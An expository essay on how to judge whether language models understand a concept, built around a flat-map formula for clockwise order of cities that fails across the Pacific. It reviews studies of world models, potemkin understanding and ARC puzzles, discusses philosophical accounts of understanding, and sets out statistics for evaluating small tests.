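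The five formulas may be weaker evidence than they seem. A search that has to fit some formula to badly wrong forces will return something, and it could easily return a different formula for each sample even if the model doesn't have five rules. The wrong forces are better evidence, because they show that whatever the model used to predict orbits did not carry over to a closely related task.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello, a board game on 64 squares. They trained several networks on records of games until the move each ranked first was legal at least 99% of the time. When they trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept as much of the board as its training required, which was still a good deal. After training on game records,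 a transformer could learn to predict which player had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without that training. Similarly, a flat map of the Americas holds everything about the globe needed to answer Davis's twelve questions.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed "outcome", which was the force of gravity, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the arithmetic is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the sample prompt, the outcome times the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212 at the first two known points, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives the missing values. But the prompt did not mention forces, and it asked for all 450 numbers in one answer. The models may have failed because the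 task was long rather than because they had not learned the law of gravity.

### A model that learned Kepler's method

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded their transformer's data. Their encoding sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of only about 0.86. Without reliable distances, the model could not apply a law that depends on them.

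Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which taught the model to cope with its own small errors. It then predicted orbits well. What it had learned depended on how many past positions it could see. They measured this with linear probes for the dimensions of the ellipse and for the force:

| Past positions the model could see | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
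|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model encoded the ellipse accurately when it was given many past positions, as in Kepler's method, and encoded the force accurately when it was given only two, as in Newton's. These results come from probes, which find information that the model may not use. The task was also easier than the original one because every planet orbited a sun of the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

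Of the shortcuts in these studies, Kepler's ellipse is the most like the flat-map method. It is exact for any one planet orbiting one sun, and physicists know where it fails, for example when a third heavy body pulls the planet off course. Liu and colleagues' models with a long view, which used the ellipse, also made smaller errors than those with a short view, which used the law. An evaluator who looked only at predictions would therefore have picked the ellipse. Liu and colleagues still consider finding the law the real scientific achievement, because they expect the law to work in situations unlike any in the training data.

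Their result also suggests that the form of the input can influence which method a model uses. A model that starts from longitude and latitude already has the two numbers the shoelace formula needs, but it would have to convert them to unit vectors for the spherical test. Nobody seems to have tried giving a language model the vectors instead.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams for people include only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this usually works because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a teacher can choose a few questions that reveal all of them. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

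A set of questions is a "keystone" for a concept if none of the ways people misinterpret the concept would produce correct answers to all of them. A person who answers them all correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same conclusion follows for a language model only if any misunderstanding it might have is one that people also have. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

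One study tested whether language models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write an example that met given requirements, and edit one. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that it did not rhyme.

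The overall failure rates were 0.55 for recognising, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for recognising because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so 0.55 means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. They give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make, but they have no measured failure rate for people, such as how often someone who can define a Shakespearean sonnet fails to edit one.

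In a second test, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was valid. On a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.03. In a third test, the models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. GPT-4o scored 0.46 and o3-mini scored 0.66. Since o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on the second test but worse on the third, the two tests do not measure a single quality that o3-mini has more of.

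o1-preview's behaviour on the city questions was almost the opposite of a potemkin. It wrote down a formula and followed it. If it had used the same formula on San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, the wrong answer would have been consistent with its right ones. The idea of a keystone still helps, because it shows that the twelve questions are not a keystone even for people. Someone who pictures a wall map with Greenwich in the middle would get all twelve right and might get Perth wrong.

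### Familiar rules in unfamiliar places

The gap between stating something and using it also appears in questions about what other people know and believe, but its size varies a great deal between sets of questions. On one set in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model from Meta identified the person's mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted or judged their behaviour correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second set, no model had a gap of more than 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on questions about behaviour than on identifying the mental state.

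*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a failure more like the flat-map method. Three leading models had to discover the law of an imaginary world, in which one rate of decay per second applies to four very different kinds of process, and then calculate with it. None of the 15 trials passed every stage, and 8 failed at the first, discovering the law. The typical later error was to name the law correctly but then calculate with a formula from ordinary physics, which is exact and general in our world but does not hold in the imaginary one. Fifteen trials are too few to say how common this error is.

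### Right grid, wrong rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler collection of 480 puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. People got 91% of them right and GPT-4 got 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 77%, compared with 73% for people when only their first attempt counted.

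Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule as well as produce the answer grid for each puzzle. They then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary and exist only because the researchers had to turn the grids into text.

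These are the results for models that could also run Python programs, in percent:

| | Right grids, text | Right grids resting on an unintended or wrong rule, text | Right grids, images | Intended rule found, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

In text, the score overstated how often o3 had found the intended idea. In images, the score understated this for the models, because they often stated the right rule and then failed to draw the grid. An evaluator who marked only the grids would have missed most of what Gemini could do with images.

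About 7% of people's correct grids rested on an unintended or wrong rule. The gap between people and o3 may be smaller than this suggests, because the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the human rules. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers standing for colours, so they could not base a mistaken rule on those numbers, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the grid matched the stated rule.

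They also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, so the score depended partly on the digits.

Rewriting San Francisco's longitude as 237.58 is a similar change of label, and it reverses the flat-map method's answer for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth. The two cases differ, though, because colour numbers carry no information about which shape is on top, while longitudes give real east-west positions except across the antimeridian.

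Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. The model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare, so a language model does not necessarily use the same method each time it tries a puzzle. Davis's inference that o1-preview would get nine unasked questions right depends on the model using the same method for all twelve.

### One rule, five uses

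In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the grid puzzles with the idea of potemkins. A model that has found the rule should be able to write a program that applies it, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting one. The researchers tested five models on 400 ARC puzzles. The last column multiplies a model's five success rates, which gives the share of puzzles on which it would pass all five tests if the results were independent. All figures are percentages.

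| Model | Right output grid | All five uses right | Expected if the uses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

Much of the drop from the first column to the second comes from requiring success on all five uses, since a model that succeeds 85% of the time at each of five independent tasks will succeed at all five only 44% of the time. Every model did better than the figure in its last column, so success on one use is somewhat correlated with success on the others. The ranking also changes, as Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but roughly equalled Claude on all five uses.

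PotARCin also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer in another use was wrong, the program agreed with the answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a fully correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. It is more useful to measure how often models with a correct program made errors in the other uses. Across the published counts for the five models, they erred 7% of the time when judging a single pair, 16% when inventing one and 10% when working backwards. Those are real inconsistencies, but they are much smaller than the gap in the table suggests.

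On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models produced 17–64% of the output grids but managed all five uses on only 1–8% of the puzzles. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague could produce the output grid. They did not test people on the other uses, so it is unclear how much worse the models did than people would.

The researchers also ran the programs on a much wider range of grids than the examples covered, and only about 3% were right. They do not blame the models, because the examples gave little reason to expect the wider rule. Davis's prompt had a similar gap, since its worked example involved three American cities. But o1-preview could also draw on its training data, which contain many statements that the Earth is round.

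*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) looked for partial rules by using ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so it evidently had a dependable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. The flat-map method would instead get ten out of ten for cities in the Americas and start failing only on questions about cities elsewhere.

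Too few examples may be one cause of partial rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples per puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, the figure was 58%, better than any of the large models. They also found that Qwen's activations tended to group puzzles by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving a shape, even when the grids looked quite different. They did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the grouping may play no part in solving the puzzles.

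### Do newer models and people pass?

Several of these gaps narrow when models reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses in PotARCin on 37.6% of the puzzles with extended reasoning and on 21.8% without it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing the acceptable answers. Without reasoning, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.93–0.96 at judging in the simplest tasks, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. Reasoning closed the gap where the model could carry out a rule step by step.

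Orientation questions are of that kind, but reasoning helps in two ways. It makes a model more likely to apply its chosen formula without mistakes, which would not correct the answer for Perth. It can also lead the model to take into account that the short way from San Francisco to Tokyo crosses the Pacific. o1-preview already reasoned at length, and it still used the flat formula on the questions it got, where doing so did not make its answers wrong.

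Some of these tests also set a standard that people do not meet. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 language models on everyday problems about cause and effect. People and models made similar mistakes when a single word was changed so that the right answer changed. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models said which features distinguish one emotion from another and also rated situations on those features. People's stated criteria did not correspond to their ratings, while the models' criteria corresponded moderately or strongly. If agreement between a stated rule and behaviour were the mark of understanding, the models would understand emotions better than the people did.

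The evidence on people is mixed, however. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) examines how much of an object has to be a given colour before someone calls the object that colour. People stated a threshold and kept to it, but models that process images did not.

Tests that separate a shortcut from the intended method can also find evidence for the intended method. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that transformers worked out a rule absent from their training data, in a test meant to rule out interpolation between known examples. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes three families of tasks with invented languages, each meant to exclude a simpler explanation of success, such as copying the style of the prompt. The models' answers shifted in the direction expected from the meaning of the rules, though less reliably for the harder rules. The paper adds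 that correct output is evidence of an abstract rule inside the model but does not show how the model implements it. Similarly, a correct answer about Perth would be evidence against the flat-map method with raw longitudes but would not identify the model's method, since a model that counted longitude from 0 to 360 would give the same answer.

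## What would count as understanding here?

An evaluator who knew exactly which method produced an answer would still have to decide whether using that method counts as understanding. Philosophers and teachers have long disagreed about what understanding requires. It helps to first separate four things that a correct answer to an orientation question could rest on.

### Four ways to be right

The solver may remember the answer. Someone who had memorized Davis's twelve published solutions would score 12 out of 12 but have no way to work out the answer to a thirteenth question.

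The solver may follow a surface cue, a feature of the question that happens to correlate with the right answer. For example, answering "clockwise" whenever the second city is north of the third, and "counterclockwise" otherwise, gets eight of the twelve questions right. Those eight all list the westernmost city first, and a route that starts in the west and then visits the more northern of the other two cities usually runs clockwise. The rule succeeds this often only because of the order in which Davis listed his cities.

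The solver may have a general procedure that works only in a limited domain. The flat-map method is an example. It needs no stored answers and doesn't depend on how the question lists the cities.

Finally, the solver may have a procedure and also know where it applies. Such a solver could use the same formula for Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, and its written working would probably look the same, since a question about these cities gives it no reason to mention the Pacific. The fact that o1-preview didn't mention the limits of its method is therefore poor evidence that it didn't know them.

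To count as knowing where the formula applies, a model would need more than a warning about the 180° line, which is another rule with its own limits. The warning would help with San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, but not with Paris, Irkutsk and Moscow, which are far from that line. The usual remedy of moving the cut in the map also isn't reliable for routes around a pole.

A model could also check the intermediate results of its own arithmetic. When the formula gets Perth wrong, it produces a difference in longitude of 262 degrees, although no two places on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart by the short way round. Such a large difference is a sign that something may be wrong, but it isn't proof, because the formula produces a difference of 297 degrees for Auckland, Seattle and Minneapolis and still gets the right answer.

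The most useful thing to know is why the formula works. It calculates a signed area from distances across and up a flat map, so it gives the correct direction on the ground only if the map puts the cities on the correct sides of one another. A solver who knows this can work out, without learning each case separately, that the formula can fail when the cities lie on both sides of the 180° line, or of Greenwich if longitudes are counted from 0 to 360.

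### Rules without reasons

This problem also arises in teaching. *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) argues that people in mathematics education use the word "understanding" for two different things. Relational understanding is knowing what to do and why, while instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had earlier dismissed the instrumental kind as "rules without reasons", but came to see that it is exactly what many pupils and teachers mean by "understanding". A pupil who has just learned that the area of a rectangle is length times breadth will point to a page of right answers as proof that he understands, and in the instrumental sense he does.

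One boy whom Skemp helped did with triangles what the flat-map method does with cities. He had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by subtracting the sum of the other two from 180°, and he got ten questions right. The next five questions were about exterior angles, which lie between one side and the extension of its neighbour. He used the same method and got all five wrong. If two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°, the third is 70° and the exterior angle beside it is 110°, but his method gives 70° for both. The third angle and the exterior angle are equal only when both are 90°.

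The same boy multiplied decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers together. He did the same with division and found that 4.8 ÷ 0.6 was 0.08, when it is 8. When each number has one decimal place, dropping the points makes both numbers ten times larger. Their product is then a hundred times too large, and putting back two decimal places corrects it. In the division, making both numbers ten times larger leaves the answer unchanged, so it needs no correction. A pupil who knew why the rule worked for multiplication would also have known that it didn't apply to division. Skemp did not think the boy was stupid, since the boy was extending what he knew to new questions, as anyone might.

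Skemp also made the case for instrumental methods, which are often quicker and more reliable. Mathematicians who know the reasons behind a rule frequently use it without thinking about them, so a correct page of work is little evidence of which kind of understanding produced it. He compared the two kinds to two ways of knowing a town. On a first visit he learned a few fixed routes, such as from his lodgings to a colleague's office, and later he explored until he had a mental map. Someone who watched him walk from one place to another could not have told which he was using. The difference would appear if he took a wrong turning, because he would need the map to find another way.

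Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a pupil whose rules were much worse than that. Benny was twelve and had worked since second grade in Individually Prescribed Instruction, an American programme in which pupils studied alone and moved on after scoring at least 80% on a test. He was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger talked with Benny and found that he turned a fraction into a decimal by adding its numerator and denominator and then placing a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5.

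That rule doesn't work for any useful range of problems, though it happens to get 5/5 right. Another of Benny's rules is closer to the flat-map method. He counted decimal places when he multiplied, which correctly gave 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, but he did the same when he added, which gave 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07.

Benny kept passing because some of his rules gave right answers to the exercises he met, and when he fell short of 80% he looked for the pattern in the answer key and changed his answers to fit. The marking gave him little reason to doubt his rules, because the key accepted only one form of each answer. A pupil who wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2 lost the mark. Benny noticed this and wrongly concluded that many of his other rejected answers were also correct but written in a different form.

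Measuring things made Benny doubt his rule for written sums. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and a friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0. His rule gave 30.30, so he looked for an explanation. He could notice the conflict because he had a second way to reach the answer that didn't depend on the rule. A solver with a globe, or a mental picture of one, has the same advantage over a solver with only the formula.

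Benny is a single case, and Erlwanger blamed his trouble largely on a programme that rewarded right answers however a pupil reached them. But his case shows that a person can do well on tests while following badly mistaken rules, so this is not peculiar to language models.

### Understanding as an ability

Many philosophers think of understanding as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how a change in one part will affect the rest. The argument for this view is that understanding something means grasping what depends on what, and that this grasp consists in being able to tell what would change if things were different. If both premises are true, a system that can answer questions about the effects of a wide range of changes understands the matter, however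 it works internally.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, built an account of explanation around questions of this sort. Alison Hills, who works on moral knowledge, says understanding requires what she calls cognitive control. Someone may take a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how that reason supports the conclusion. Hills holds that to understand, the person must be able to use the connection to draw other conclusions.

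The flat-map method does rather well by this standard. It gives the right answer if Atlanta is moved further north or two of the cities swap places. But it can fail when a point crosses the 180° meridian. Suppose a ship sails east from Japan to San Francisco along the parallel of 37.77° N. On the globe, the route from the ship to Tokyo to Perth and back runs counterclockwise throughout the open-ocean crossing. When the ship is at 179.9° E, the shoelace formula gives about +2,670, which correctly indicates counterclockwise. About 18 kilometres later, at 179.9° W, it gives about −21,660, which wrongly indicates clockwise.

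Woodward holds that generalizations differ by degree in the range of changes they survive. On that approach, a model that uses the flat-map method understands a good deal about direction in the Americas and much less about direction across the Pacific.

In the eclipse problems from the same collection, Davis found that o1-preview correctly worked out what an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility, on the near side of the moon, would see. When the problem moved the astronaut to the far side, o1-preview gave the same answers, although the moon would now hide the Earth. In another problem, it assumed that a circle drawn on the Earth's surface through Cairo, Beijing and Moscow was a great circle, but the great circle through Cairo and Beijing misses Moscow by about 19 degrees, or 2,100 kilometres. These tasks differ from the orientation questions, but they make it less safe to assume that o1-preview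 would have noticed the trouble with Perth.

Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, objects that the abilities in question are nothing special. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red would normally have noticed if it had been green, so ordinary knowledge already involves responding to how things might have been. Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher, makes a similar point about scientists, who rule out bad explanations through ordinary testing. If they are right, a model that answers every what-if question correctly has shown that it knows a great deal about directions, and calling this "understanding" doesn't credit it with any further mental ability. A defender of the ability view could accept this without giving up much, because an evaluator still wants to know over what range the answers can be trusted, whatever the ability is called.

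Some philosophers would accept that o1-preview could understand a single case without understanding the whole range of cases. Hills and Duncan Pritchard think that understanding is compatible with a certain kind of luck. In a standard example, a man wants to know why his house burned down. He could have found many plausible but false explanations, but he happens to consult the one source that correctly blames the wiring. They hold that he understands why the house burned, even though he was partly lucky. o1-preview was perhaps lucky in a similar way, because Davis's questions stayed in the Western Hemisphere. If so, it could have understood why one particular route is clockwise without having any general understanding of clockwise order on the Earth.

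### Does it matter what happens inside?

A different tradition holds that good answers, in whatever range, are not enough. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who reads no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. The book explains which Chinese characters to send out in response to the characters that come in. His argument runs as follows:

1. The person follows the rules that a computer would follow if it ran a program for answering questions in Chinese.
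2. The answers are as good as those of a native speaker.
3. The person understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The shoelace formula can be used in a simple version of his Chinese room thought experiment. A clerk receives six numbers and a printed sheet that explains which to subtract and multiply, and writes "clockwise" if the result is negative. The clerk will get all twelve of Davis's questions right without learning that the numbers have anything to do with cities.

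The best-known reply is that the clerk is only part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the clerk, the sheet and the numbers together. Searle answered that the person could memorise the whole rule book and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this only moves the system inside the person's head. Searle's argument also applies equally to every program. It implies that a clerk who worked through the spherical test, with a second sheet of warnings about when to use it, would understand no more geography than the clerk with the shoelace formula. The argument therefore can't be used to identify what o1-preview lacked that a better program might have.

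In a 1981 argument, Ned Block did distinguish between programs. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to some length and looks up each reply. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, but it only looks them up, which is not intelligence. Whether something is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how it arrives at its replies.

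A lookup table could answer every orientation question about a fixed list of places. For a thousand cities, it would hold 166 million answers of one binary digit each, or 21 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. People often object that such a machine could never exist because the table would need more entries than the universe has room for, so in practice anything that talks well must be doing something cleverer. That is a good objection for conversation, but it doesn't apply to a task this small. If the table's maker filled it in using the spherical test, it would even be right about Perth, where the flat-map method is wrong. Yet it couldn't answer a question about a town not on the list, or about what would happen if Atlanta lay further north. The table would score higher than the flat-map method, even though almost nobody would call its process understanding.

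### Competence in degrees

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, accepted that competence can come without comprehension but drew a less severe conclusion. A calculator adds correctly without knowing what arithmetic is, and animals have evolved to do sensible things without knowing why those things are sensible. Dennett held that comprehension develops gradually from competences like these, so it need not begin at any single point.

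Critics can fairly ask what comprehension adds to competence. If it is just more competence, Dennett's view is hard to distinguish from the view that understanding is an ability, and if it is something else, he needs to explain what it is. For orientation questions, the extra competence is at least easy to identify as the ability to tell which questions the flat-map formula suits.

The debate over language models is similar. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the arguments about whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike way. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they offer no definition of their own, but conclude that researchers need to define different modes of understanding and that a machine's may differ from a person's. *Understanding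 Understanding* also places Davis and his frequent co-author Gary Marcus among the sceptics, because they collect mistakes that they take to show a lack of understanding.

Davis himself has acknowledged, though, that mistakes are awkward evidence. In their study of GPT-4, he and Aaronson labelled some errors "misunderstood problem" and others "wrong analysis", meaning that a grader would say a human who made the error had grasped the problem but set it up badly. They called applying these labels to AI "reckless anthropomorphism" and meant the labels only as suggestive. A person who answered "clockwise" for Perth after writing out the shoelace formula would probably get "wrong analysis".

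Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to settle such cases by looking inside the model. They note that sceptics in effect treat language models as approximations to Block's machine, and argue that research on the models' internal workings makes this view hard to defend. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding links many descriptions of a thing to one internal representation. State-of-the-world understanding connects those representations to capture facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

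Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore also influenced what the model wrote.

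An effect called grokking is evidence that a network can move from stored facts to a principle. For a long time the network seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly starts to get new examples right, and its internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

Compactness is a sensible sign that a model has stopped memorising, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the right principle. A researcher who found either the flat-map method or the spherical test inside a model would have found a compact mechanism that connects many facts, even though the two disagree about Perth.

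Beckmann and Queloz also stress that simple and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model. They recommend asking which of them the model uses for a given task, rather than how to classify language models as a whole.

### People use flat maps too

An obvious objection to holding any of this against o1-preview is that people might solve the questions in much the same way. Davis and Aaronson expected people to picture the geography or look at a map, and the map most people would use is flat. Someone who traces Chicago, New York and Atlanta on a page of an atlas does by eye what the formula does with numbers, so if the formula is a shortcut, tracing the map is one too.

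For the twelve questions this is correct, and o1-preview deserves as much credit as the person with the atlas. The test is whether the solver notices when the method stops applying, as it does across the Pacific. A person who sees San Francisco and Tokyo on opposite sides of a wall map can remember that the map's two edges are the same line on the ground, and then use a globe or a map centered on the Pacific.

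The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Greco with distinguishing the vehicle of understanding from the thing understood. A good map of midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the streets are what a person understands by using it. Someone who distinguishes the two knows that the edge of the paper isn't the edge of the city. The flat-map method has only the vehicle, since nothing in the calculation represents the fact that the map's two edges meet on the globe.

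People do not necessarily do better. Davis reported no human answers to the question about Perth, and plenty of people might get it wrong. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when their explanations are badly wrong. A student could also type coordinates into a spreadsheet and copy out the sign of the result without thinking about the Earth. That student would know no more about where the formula applies than what is in the written method, and it would be unfair to credit them with understanding just for being human.

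### Knowing a limit without using it

A model may well explain correctly, when asked directly, that the shoelace formula fails when a route crosses the 180° line, yet still apply the formula to the raw coordinates of San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth. In the experiments on potemkin understanding, models that could define a concept often failed to use it. People do this too. Programmers who know that the Earth is round write map software with the same fault.

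Benny showed the same split. Erlwanger gave him remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now write 29/10 correctly as 2.9. He also answered 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10 but 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. When Erlwanger showed him the two answers together, he defended both on the grounds that only one of the sums had decimals in it. He could convert these fractions to decimals, but he didn't use that knowledge to correct the way he added decimals.

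Whether such a solver understands depends on which account one accepts. Linda Zagzebski puts weight on being able to give reasons, so her account can give the model some credit for its explanation. On Hills's view the model falls short, because it cannot work with the connection it describes. Hills's view seems better here. A limit that a solver recalls only when asked does nothing to prevent the wrong answer, and preventing it is the reason for wanting the solver to know the limit. The knowledge still has some value, because a single reminder might be enough to bring it into use, which no reminder could do for a solver that had only the formula.

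Knowing where a method applies also includes knowing when no warning is needed. A model that attached a warning about the shape of the Earth to every orientation question would catch the problem with Perth, but it would also warn about Chicago, New York and Atlanta, where the flat-map formula works.

A solver that always used the spherical test would get the Perth question right without noticing the 180° line, because the line makes no difference to that method. But it might not know why the test works, in which case its understanding would still be what Skemp calls instrumental. Questions about cities would hardly ever expose this, since the method works for almost all of them. Davis's question about drawing the digit 6 could, because a solver who knows what the calculation is for can follow the pen round the loop without coordinates.

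## How should an evaluator decide?

Before asking whether a model understands clockwise order, an evaluator has to rule out guessing. An orientation question has two possible answers, so a guesser gets all n questions right with probability (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 8 for the three questions Davis ran, and it would be 1 in 4,096 for all twelve.

When some answers are wrong, the evaluator counts all the ways to score at least that well. Of the 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 220 have exactly nine of twelve questions right, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and one has all twelve. That makes 299 patterns, so a guesser scores nine or more about 7% of the time. Davis applied the same reasoning to seven other problems in his collection, about people who live a given distance from a lake, a pond or an ocean. o1-preview got six right, and he noted that this does not exclude guessing,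 because a guesser does at least that well one time in sixteen.

### How much a perfect score leaves open

Researchers often calculate a score's error bar as √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of right answers and N is the number of questions. When every answer is right, p is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, however few questions there were. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

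They recommend two replacements, both easy to work out by hand for a perfect score. If a model answers all n questions correctly, the Wilson interval has a lower limit of n/(n + 3.84). The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a lower limit of 0.025 raised to the power 1/(n + 1). Three right answers out of three are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 44% by the Wilson method, or 40% by the Bayesian one. For twelve out of twelve, the limits are 76% and 75%. A model would need 73 right answers in a row to raise the Wilson limit to 95%.

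Both intervals describe accuracy on further questions from the same pool. A thousand right answers about cities in the Americas would give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy on such questions, but no evidence that it can correctly answer a question about San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth.

### Odds between methods

Bayes' rule shows what a set of answers adds to the case for one method over another:

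new odds = old odds × (probability of the answers under method A ÷ probability under method B)

Let A be a sound method, such as the spherical test, and B the flat-map method. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks them equally likely, and that a model using either one slips on 5% of questions. Both methods give the right answers to Davis's twelve questions apart from slips, so each has a probability of 0.95¹², or 0.54, of a perfect score. The likelihood ratio between A and B is therefore 1, and a perfect score leaves the odds even, though it favours either method over guessing by about 2,200 to 1.

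A single diagnostic question, by contrast, mainly distinguishes a sound method from the flat-map method. On San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, a model with a sound method answers correctly 95% of the time, while a model with the flat-map method answers correctly only by mistake, 5% of the time. If the two methods start out equally likely, a right answer makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of the sound method, and a wrong answer makes them 19 to 1 in favour of the flat-map method. But a right answer favours the sound method over guessing by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9 to 1, so a test needs both ordinary and diagnostic questions.

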